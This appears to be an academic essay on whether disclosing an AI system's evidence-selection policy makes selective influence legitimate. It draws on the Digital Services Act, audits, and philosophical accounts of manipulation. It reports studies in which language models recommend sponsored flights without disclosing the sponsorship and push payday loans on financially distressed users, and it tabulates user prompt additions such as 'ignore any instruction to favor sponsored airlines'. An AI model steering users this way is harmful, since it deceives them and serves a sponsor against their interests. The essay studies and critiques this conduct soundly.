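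A disclosure can also be true but selective. A travel site could announce that its assistant compares prices and schedules without mentioning the sponsorship agreement. The assistant can also leave sponsorship out of its replies. In another of Maier and colleagues' tests, the user had already chosen an unsponsored airline. GPT-4o still brought up a sponsored alternative 79% of the time, and in 71% of those replies it did not clearly disclose the sponsorship.

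Disclosures also go out of date. Article 27 of the *Digital Services Act* requires platforms to list the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, and platforms must tell users about significant changes to those terms. But a platform can retrain its ranking model without changing the listed parameters, so the selection may change while the disclosure stays the same.

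Finally, a disclosure may describe a model's instructions correctly but not its behavior. When Maier and colleagues added an instruction that GPT-4o should serve only the customer, its recommendations of the sponsored flight fell from 45% to 26%. The site could then truthfully have told users that its assistant was instructed to serve only them, even though the assistant still recommended the more expensive flight about a quarter of the time. Similarly, Assefa and Cho's model usually failed to mention a conflict between its documents, although it had been instructed to do so.

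### What outside checks can establish

Under the *Digital Services Act*, platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. Auditors get access to the company's data and premises, and their fee may not depend on the result. They examine whether the company has met its duties under the law, so they can check whether the published parameters are the most significant ones. A positive opinion does not mean that users end up with accurate beliefs. Researchers without such access have a harder time checking, and *Regulating high-reach AI* notes that platforms' terms of service have hampered independent studies.

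Outsiders can still test a system by sending it many queries, which works best when they know the pool of evidence it selects from. Suppose an auditor gives the assistant ten studies, four of them favorable, and it shows three favorable ones. Only four of the 120 ways to choose three studies from ten include no unfavorable study, so a random choice would produce this result one time in 30. If the assistant does the same with a second pool of this kind, the chance of both results occurring at random is one in 900. A user who does not know how many studies in each pool are favorable would need many more answers to become equally suspicious. An auditor who only counted how often each message appears might never notice anything wrong, as with the car dealer who kept his pass rate at exactly 60%.

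Rare behavior is harder to rule out. If an auditor finds no sponsored recommendation in 200 tries, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%, at 95% confidence. A system may also behave differently if it or its operator can detect the test.

The measuring tool can also be wrong. Maier and colleagues used another language model to judge which flight each reply recommended. In their first attempt, the judge was cut off before giving its verdicts, so they measured a sponsored rate of 4.7%, whereas the original study implied about 65%. After they fixed this, three different judges still gave rates of 47%, 65% and 71% for the same replies. An audit's percentage is therefore hard to interpret unless the auditors publish their full method.

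Outsiders can use logs to check what happened in a single case. A complete log of an answer would record the search queries, the pages returned, and the pages the model opened and cited, so anyone with the log could recount a tally the assistant had disclosed. But outsiders have to know that the log is complete, and Strauss and colleagues suspected that OpenAI's logs were not. If an operator published a digital fingerprint of each log when the system created it, outsiders could detect any later change to the log, but not whether something had been left out from the start.

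Developers can also monitor the model's internal activity. Assefa and Cho suggest doing this to detect cases in which the model has settled on one of two conflicting documents without mentioning the conflict. They took 109 answers in which their small model had failed to describe the conflict as instructed, and found that adjusting its internal activity made it do so in 46. This kind of check requires access to the model's internals, which users and most auditors of commercial systems do not have.

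A legal duty gives the operator a reason to make a disclosure true, though it cannot establish that the disclosure is true. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* puts the maximum fine for breaking that article at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. For many breaches of the political advertising rules, the maximum is 6% of annual income or turnover. Such penalties work only if someone can detect a breach. Another advantage of the tally is that one study the assistant found but did not count is enough to prove it wrong, while it is much harder to prove that "relevance" was not among a platform's most significant criteria.

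A duty could also require the operator to follow a published policy until it announces a change. This would bring AI systems closer to the commitment that Bayesian persuasion assumes. But as the judge's case showed, a sender can follow a public rule and still leave the receiver no better off than if she had ignored him.

### Needing to know less about the rule

Users can also ask questions in a way that leaves the system less room for selection. Maier and colleagues tested four short additions to the user's request for a flight, with these results:

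| What the user added | Sponsored flight recommended, ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore any instruction to favor sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

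With GPT-4o, asking for the table worked better than the operator's instruction to serve the customer, which had left the rate at 26%. The user also did not need to know that the site had sponsors. The two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, are old, but some of the open models date from 2026.

Naming a criterion may have helped the user more than the table did. In the open models, asking for the cheapest acceptable flight worked almost as well without a table. But most questions have no criterion as simple as price. The experiment also hid no options from the user, because both flights were already in the conversation. If an assistant has left out seven of ten studies, a neutral table of the other three will not reveal them. The user would do better to ask how many studies the assistant found and how many were unfavorable, although she would then depend on an honest answer.

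Some users cannot compare options at all. In another test, Maier and colleagues told the models to promote payday lenders, which make short-term loans. When a user described financial distress, the ten open models promoted these loans in 96% of replies, and the two OpenAI models did so every time. The researchers did not try the four additions in this test, and they argue that only safety training can protect such users.

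A second source can help a great deal if it has the opposite aim. Suppose a rival company's assistant draws on the same ten studies and shows three unfavorable ones whenever it can. If each assistant finds three studies for its side, the user knows that between three and seven of the ten are favorable, and her posterior should be 28%. If the rival cannot find three unfavorable studies, at least eight are favorable, and her posterior should be at least 97%. Over many products, she would be right 83% of the time, compared with 58% with the first assistant alone. Neither assistant gives a balanced picture, but she can draw these conclusions because she knows what each would have shown her if it could.

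A second assistant with the same aim and the same pool of studies would add no information, because it too could show three favorable studies. Users who compare two chatbots seldom know whether the chatbots share an aim and sources. Both may have learned from the same text, or both may be citing the seller's website.

Users can also choose the selection rule. If a platform offers several ways of ranking items, Article 27 requires it to let users switch between them easily and at any time. *Recommender systems*, a compliance guide, adds that very large platforms must offer at least one option that does not rely on profiling, such as a feed sorted by date.

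A simple selection rule can make the naive calculation correct. Suppose the user asks for the three most recent studies, and a study's date has nothing to do with its result. If all three are favorable, 89% is the right answer, however many other studies exist, because the selection did not depend on the results. But a seller who knows that people sort by date can hold back favorable studies and release them at the right moment, which would make 89% too high again.

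## Whether disclosure makes selective influence legitimate

When people object that an AI system gives them one-sided evidence, they often mean that it does so without their knowledge. If that were the only problem, a company could solve it by disclosing its curation policy. The argument for this view has three premises:

1. Influencing people with selected true evidence is manipulative because they cannot see the selection.
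2. Disclosing the policy ends the hiding.
3. Nothing else is wrong with this kind of influence.

If all three are true, influence by selected evidence is legitimate whenever the sender discloses his policy. "Legitimate" means that the people it affects have no good moral complaint about it.

They could have at least three complaints. *Deception* is deliberately causing someone to believe something false. *Manipulation* is harder to define, but is roughly steering someone's choices without properly engaging her judgment. *Lack of authority* concerns the sender's position rather than his methods. He controls what other people see, but nobody with the right to give him that control has done so.

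Deception, manipulation and lack of authority can each occur without the others. If an assistant shows a user three favorable studies, the company behind it deceives her if it intends her to take them for a typical sample. Someone who openly nags a friend into lending him money may manipulate her without deceiving her. A platform that chose every post honestly and fairly could still lack the authority to decide what a whole country reads.

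### Whether manipulation has to be hidden

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) give the best-known defense of the first premise in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*. They define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting her weaknesses as a decision-maker. An influence is covert if she is unaware of it and could not easily become aware of it by trying. Rational persuasion and coercion are both open. A robber with a gun, for example, wants his victim to understand what he is doing. Someone who knows about an influence can allow for it when she decides, and a manipulator takes this ability away.

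The definition fits the three favorable studies well. A user who knows the selection rule and the size of the pool can lower her estimate from 89% to 55%. If she knows neither, she can't make this correction, so the company has in effect decided for her how much the evidence should count. Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation harms its target even if she ends up better off, because it harms the way she decides. They add that a large enough benefit can sometimes justify it, as when manipulating someone is the only way to save her life. *Autonomy and online manipulation* counters that people can remain fully autonomous while being manipulated, so researchers would have to test whether manipulative technology makes them less autonomous.

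Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, rejects the definition itself, because some manipulation is open. In an example he takes from Barnhill, a father who thinks New York is dangerous keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes there. She feels so guilty that she cancels her trip, although he has hidden nothing. In another, from Gorin, a worker competing with a recovering alcoholic for a promotion drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and praises drunkenness, and makes no secret of wanting her to relapse. Klenk's own example is a moderate Republican who believes that Twitter's algorithm favors posts that stir up emotion. She knows that the radicals she follows are trying to provoke her, but they still make her angrier at the media and the left.

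Susser and colleagues suspect that in most apparent cases of open manipulation, the manipulator has tried to hide his strategy and failed. This may be true of some guilt trips, but not of the man who announces that he wants his rival to relapse.

Klenk also objects that if manipulation has to be hidden by definition, a car salesman who plays on a buyer's pride stops manipulating her as soon as she notices what he is doing. Klenk argues that whether the salesman manipulates her should depend on what he does, not on how alert she is. Otherwise the obvious remedy for manipulation would be to educate the public, even where restraining the manipulators would be fairer.

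In Klenk's view, a manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and is indifferent to whether his method of influence reveals to her any reasons she may have for it. Suppose a company shows a user three favorable studies because they help sell its product, and would have shown them whether or not they gave her a good reason to buy. By Klenk's definition, the company is manipulating her, and disclosing its selection policy would not change why it chose those studies.

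Christiano (2021), in *Algorithms, Manipulation, and Democracy*, raises two objections to views of this kind. First, some manipulators are not indifferent, since they would rather give good reasons but expect these to fail and care more about the result. Second, someone may give excellent reasons even though he would have used any method that worked. Suppose all ten studies of a product are favorable, and the company shows all ten only because this sells best. The user has the complete evidence and draws the right conclusion, so it seems odd to say that the company has manipulated her.

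Klenk would probably accept this result. He grants that his definition covers many ordinary sales, but replies that manipulation is not always wrong. If so, showing that a company manipulates its users does not settle whether its influence is legitimate.

Christiano offers a sufficient condition for manipulation to be wrongful, rather than a complete definition of manipulation. The manipulator influences someone through flawed reasoning, knowing that the influence works because she is unaware of the flaw or unable to correct it. Without the flaw, she would have gone against his purpose. The flaw may be a false premise, such as the belief that three studies are a random sample. A company that relies on its customers' selection neglect meets this condition.

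For selected evidence, Christiano's condition is more useful than either definition because it explains why hiding the selection policy matters and why disclosing it may not be enough. Hiding the policy keeps the user from noticing her mistake. If she learns that the company selected the studies but cannot work out how much to correct for this, she is still "unable to rectify" the flaw, and the company can still exploit it.

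The accounts also differ over unintended selection. For Susser and colleagues, manipulation requires an intention to influence, so a ranking system that favors good news by accident does not manipulate anyone, however well its policy is hidden. Christiano's condition covers such a system only once the company learns of the bias and welcomes the result. But an accidental bias misleads the user just as much, so she has a reason to want disclosure even if nobody has manipulated her.

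### Published, understood and usable

The second premise treats disclosure as a single act that either happens or doesn't. But a policy is *published* if anyone may read it, *understood* if a particular user knows what it is and what it does, and *usable* if it lets her correct her belief, find the missing evidence or go elsewhere. A policy can be published without being understood, or understood without being usable. *Seeing without knowing* warns against a similar mistake in debates about algorithms, that of assuming that people who can see a system can also know how it works and govern it.

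*Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2025) gives a simplified formula for a feed score that shows how much these can differ. The formula adds up weighted predictions, as in the earlier example, with a comment counting 3 times as much as a like and a share 10 times as much. The score also rises with the time the user will probably spend on a post, and falls for probable fake accounts, low-quality news and clickbait.

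Suppose a platform published this formula. Most users could understand it, and they would learn that shares matter far more than likes. Suppose also that 70% of the posts a user sees about a new law are angry, and she wants to know how many people are angry about it. If the platform is twice as likely to show her an angry post as a calm one, 54% of all the posts about the law are angry. If it is five times as likely, only 32% are. She needs to know this ratio to tell whether most of the posts are angry, but the formula does not contain it. The ratio depends on how the platform's predictions differ between angry and calm posts, which she cannot observe.

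Even with the ratio, she could correct only for the distortion the platform adds. She still would not know how many people are angry, because those who post may be angrier than those who do not.

Susser and colleagues accept that notice alone is not enough. They argue that people would have to understand who is manipulating them, how and why to neutralize the manipulation. Notices, they add, either leave out relevant information to stay short or overwhelm people by including it. They also observe that people stop noticing a technology once they are used to it, so they see the content and forget the system that chose it.

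This is hard to reconcile with their own definition, which counts an influence as covert only if its target could not easily find out about it. If a company puts a clear explanation one click away, a user who never clicks could easily have found out, so by this definition the influence is no longer covert. Yet she may still take the three studies for a random sample, in which case the disclosure has changed how the influence is classified but not how it affects her.

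The premise is therefore true only if disclosure gives people knowledge they can use. They need not know the selection policy, since a tally of the studies would be enough.

Another difficulty is that only some people may be able to use a disclosure. Christiano argues that whether a message manipulates someone depends on the person. An informed reader may ignore a recommendation that steers a less informed one. He worries most about politics, where most citizens have little time, money or energy to become informed and are not entirely to blame for this. A technical disclosure could widen this inequality if only experts could use it to correct for the selection.

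### What else could be wrong

The prosecutor does everything the second premise requires, and the judge understands and can use what he tells her. She knows his rule exactly but still gains nothing from his evidence.

This alone may not give her a complaint, because we do not usually think a seller wrongs a customer by charging them exactly what a product is worth to them. But the innocent defendants she convicts have a very strong complaint, because she would have acquitted them if the prosecutor had investigated nothing. Telling her the rule cannot answer their complaint or those of other third parties.

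Another complaint is about power. Brown observes that because attention is limited, controlling what users see amounts to a new kind of social power. This power can be considerable even if it barely affects each person. Suppose candidate A leads candidate B by 5,050,000 votes to 4,950,000. A platform that gets 1% of A's supporters to switch moves 50,500 votes, and B wins by 1,000. Each of A's supporters had only a 1% chance of changing her mind, so she has little to complain about individually, but together they have a much stronger complaint because a private company has decided who governs them.

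Disclosure might reduce this influence, as it halved the persuasive effect in some experiments. But if it did the same here, a platform that could secretly sway 2% of A's supporters could still openly sway 1%, which is enough to decide the election. Voters would know that the platform had decided it, but they would have no more say over the result than before.

The company could reply that users agreed to its terms. Their agreement does little to justify the influence if the only alternative is to give up a service they need for work or to keep in touch with their families. The election result also affects people who have never used the platform and so never agreed to its terms.

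A better reply is that nobody authorizes newspapers either. An editor chooses which facts to print, often with a political aim, and most people in democracies think she needs no permission. On opacity, Christiano similarly notes that he does not know how a bookshop owner chooses which books to display or how campaign professionals design their advertisements, and he doubts that algorithms are different in kind. He thinks the real difference is how much data they use, how precisely they target people, and how fast they work.

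The comparison with newspapers shows that people need no authority to argue for their views, even one-sidedly, but not that they need none to decide which other speakers an audience can hear. An editor with ten competitors only argues for a view. A platform that most of a country relies on for news also decides which other speakers people can hear, and so would an editor who bought all ten competitors. The size of a sender's audience matters less here than whether its members can easily turn to another source.

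The objection about authority also applies to the most direct remedy for misleading recommendations, which is for someone to decide what people ought to see instead. That would give the platform, or the government that instructs it, even more power over them. Usable disclosure avoids this problem because it leaves the decision with the receiver, so it may be worth having even where it does not make the sender's power legitimate.

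### Whether transparency can itself manipulate

Wang's *Transparency as Manipulation?* (2022) argues that disclosure can also be a way of steering people, whereas the discussion so far assumes that it is at worst useless. The argument's main example, as Klenk's *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation* (2023) reconstructs it, is the FICO score, which over 90% of American lenders use to judge whether someone is creditworthy. The public can find out what kinds of data go into the score, where they come from and which facts count.

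Wang's argument has two steps. First, people who learn that the score rewards paying bills on time come to treat its criteria as the natural standard of a responsible borrower. The score's scientific presentation encourages this, and people become less likely to ask whether the system is arbitrary or unfair. Second, lenders benefit because disciplined borrowers are less likely to default. Since lenders are far more powerful than borrowers, Wang concludes that the disclosure exploits a weakness and is a form of manipulation.

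Something similar can happen with evidence selection. Suppose a search company announces that it ranks health pages by "authoritativeness" and explains how it measures this. Users may come to equate authority with the company's measure and stop wondering which good sources score badly on it.

Klenk thinks Wang's argument fails as it stands. People follow norms and treat them as objective all the time, often to their benefit, so this tendency is not in itself a weakness. Accepting norms uncritically can also harm people, for example by leading them to believe falsehoods, but this happens whether or not someone more powerful is involved. Exploiting a weakness is also not enough for manipulation. A manager who openly threatens an employee's career exploits her vulnerability, but this is not manipulation on the hidden-influence account that Wang draws on.

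Klenk also denies that transparency makes an unfair system worse. If borrowers already live under an unfair score, accurate information about it does not add to the unfairness. At most, they miss the benefit of a revolt that might have happened if they had stayed suspicious, which he counts as a failure to benefit them rather than a harm.

This last argument depends on what we compare the borrowers' situation with. Suppose public anger would have brought a fairer score within five years without the disclosure, but with the disclosure the old score survives for twenty. The borrowers are no worse off than they were at the start, but for fifteen years they are worse off than they would otherwise have been, and many people would call that a harm. Klenk has a stronger point when he says there is no evidence that secrecy would have led to reform, since unfair systems can last a long time even when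 nobody explains how they work.

He nevertheless accepts Wang's conclusion that transparency can be manipulative, and defends it with his own account. On this account, whether a company manipulates people depends on why it chose its method of disclosure. A company that explains its algorithm in videos does not manipulate people if it chose videos because they help people understand, but it does if it chose them to make a good impression, even if the videos happen to be informative.

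Outsiders cannot observe a company's motives, but Klenk suggests looking at which of the available methods it chose. If a company could easily have shown a tally beside each answer but instead published a forty-page statement of its commitment to balance, that choice is some evidence that informing users was not its main aim.

Klenk's list of suspect motives includes complying with a regulator, which seems to go too far. By his own definition, a manipulator aims to make someone do, think or feel something. A company that publishes a document only to satisfy the law, and does not care whether users read it, is not trying to influence them with it. Publishing the document is therefore not manipulation, even if the document is useless to users.

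None of this is an argument for secrecy. In *Why Should We Care About the Manipulative Power of Algorithmic Transparency?* (2023), a reply to a critic, Wang concludes that society has a duty to build transparency into algorithmic systems while paying attention to who holds power over whom. For a search company, this would mean telling people how it measures authority and letting them challenge that measure.

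### The publicity test

Some philosophers have instead asked whether those responsible for a hidden policy *could* make it public. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant argued that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if announcing the principle behind it would defeat its purpose. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), required the people choosing a society's principles to evaluate them on the assumption that everyone would know them. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein took the idea from Rawls in *Nudge* (2008), a book about steering people's choices by changing how they are presented. They argue that a government should not adopt a policy it would be unable or unwilling to defend publicly to its citizens, and they recommend the same rule to private companies.

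A policy passes Kant's version of the test if it would still work once people knew about it. The assistant's policy fails because a user who needs to be 80% sure before she buys would stop buying if the company announced that it shows three favorable studies whenever it can find them among ten.

The prosecutor's policy passes Kant's publicity test, because the judge already knows the policy and still convicts 60% of defendants. Bayesian persuasion is largely a theory of which selective policies still work when they are public. The test therefore cannot separate legitimate influence from illegitimate influence, and Kant did not think it could. He pointed out that a policy that can be made public is not necessarily just, since someone with overwhelming power has no need to conceal his plans.

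Thaler and Sunstein's version is more demanding if we take "defend" to mean giving reasons that the people affected could accept. The prosecutor would have to explain to the innocent defendants why he chose an investigation that incriminates three in seven of them when another would have cleared them all. His only reason is that he wants more convictions, which gives them no reason to accept his choice.

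Passing this test is different from disclosing a policy. A search engine may keep the details of its spam filter secret so that spammers cannot use them to get around it. It can defend this secrecy openly because it benefits users, and it can announce that it filters spam without saying exactly how. A travel site could announce that it recommends more expensive flights to customers who seem rich. It would then have disclosed its policy fully, but would have trouble defending it to those customers.

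Because the test is hypothetical, a company can easily persuade itself that its users would accept its reasons, and may never find out that they would not. It may also consider only its users and overlook the publishers whose pages it leaves out or the voters affected by the result. Disclosing the policy lets all these people say for themselves whether they accept it. Disclosure therefore provides good evidence of whether a policy passes the test, though a policy can pass without being disclosed.

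### Five cases

In a particular case, disclosure is *necessary* if the influence would be illegitimate without it, and *sufficient* if disclosure alone would remove every valid complaint about the influence.

| Case | Necessary? | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|
| A defense lawyer who presents only evidence that helps his client | No, if the court knows his role | No |
| A librarian who chooses books by a fair rule she has never stated | No | There is nothing to remove |
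| A doctor who tells a patient only encouraging facts | Yes | No |
| An openly partisan source with a monopoly | Yes | No |
| An AI system with a published policy that no user can apply | Not in that form | No |

The *defense lawyer* does not tell the jury what he has left out, or why. By Klenk's definition he probably manipulates them, since he would use any permitted evidence that got his client acquitted. Yet few people think he does anything wrong. The jurors know his role without being told, so he doesn't deceive them. The prosecutor can show them what he leaves out, and the law authorizes the defense lawyer to take his client's side.

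The lawyer's selective argument is legitimate only if all of these conditions hold. A lawyer who testified as a neutral expert would deceive the jury. Without a prosecutor, the jurors would have no way to learn the other side of the case, even if the lawyer admitted that he was partisan. The two rival assistants in the earlier example were useful in the same way as opposing lawyers, because each had an incentive to show what the other left out.

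The *librarian* sets out a few books on each side of a public debate, choosing the clearest and best researched. Most readers know no more about her selection rule than Christiano knows about the bookshop owner's. But she wants to help readers judge for themselves, she would explain her rule to anyone who asked, and the rest of the collection is a few steps away. She neither deceives nor manipulates readers, and the library has given her the job of choosing.

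A fair rule can still mislead people who use the display for the wrong purpose. Suppose 18 of the 20 sound books on a medical question reach the same conclusion, and the librarian sets out two books on each side. This display serves readers who want to understand the arguments, but readers who count the books will think that experts are evenly divided. If the librarian knows that many readers do this, disclosure becomes necessary, and she ought to add a note about the balance of the collection.

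Suppose a doctor wants to keep a frightened patient's spirits up before an operation. The risk of a serious complication is either 2% or 20%, and the patient thinks the two equally likely. The doctor mentions the risk only when it is 2%, so his silence means that it is 20%. A patient who does not know this policy infers nothing from his silence and still estimates the risk at 11%, the average of the two.

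Everything the doctor tells his patient is true, and he means well. But if he wants her to go on underestimating the risk, he deceives her, and the decision about the operation is hers. His policy also fails Kant's test, because a patient who knew about it would find his silence more frightening than the truth.

Telling the patient the doctor's policy is necessary but may not be enough. If the facts were less clear-cut, she might learn that he was withholding bad news without learning what it was, and she could not make an informed decision from that alone. The doctor could avoid both problems by offering not to discuss risks with any patient who would rather not hear about them, whatever the risks are. His silence would then reveal nothing about the risks, so he could announce the policy without defeating its purpose. A patient who accepted the offer would have chosen not to know, and she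 could still change her mind and ask.

The *partisan monopoly* might be the only news source in a mining town, with a notice on every page that it supports the mine. Disclosure is necessary because, without the notice, the source would mislead readers who took it to be neutral. The notice keeps it from deceiving them about its aim and, if manipulation has to be hidden, from manipulating them.

Readers who correctly discount the reports of a town's only newspaper will not, on average, make worse decisions than they would with no news. They can still reasonably complain, by comparing their situation with that of a town with two newspapers. If the mine has polluted the river, they cannot learn this just from knowing that the paper is biased. Their complaint is about the monopoly, and the remedy is a second source or a right for critics to reply in the paper. This is also the case Kant had in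 mind, since a sender without rivals can safely be open.

If the company behind the AI system with the unusable policy published the system's full ranking code and all its weights, users would be no better able to correct their beliefs than before. If the company knew this and relied on their mistakes to sell things, it would still meet Christiano's condition for wrongful manipulation. If it published the policy in this form to win users' trust, Klenk would say that the publication manipulates them too. Publication might even leave users worse off than secrecy would, if they assumed that a company with nothing to hide must be showing them balanced evidence.

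Publication in this form is not necessary either, because a tally or an independent source could give users what they need. It can still help auditors who have the skill and equipment to test the system. Most people rely on inspectors to test their drinking water, and an AI company's users could rely on auditors in the same way if the auditors were independent, reported in terms users could apply, and could make the company change its policy.
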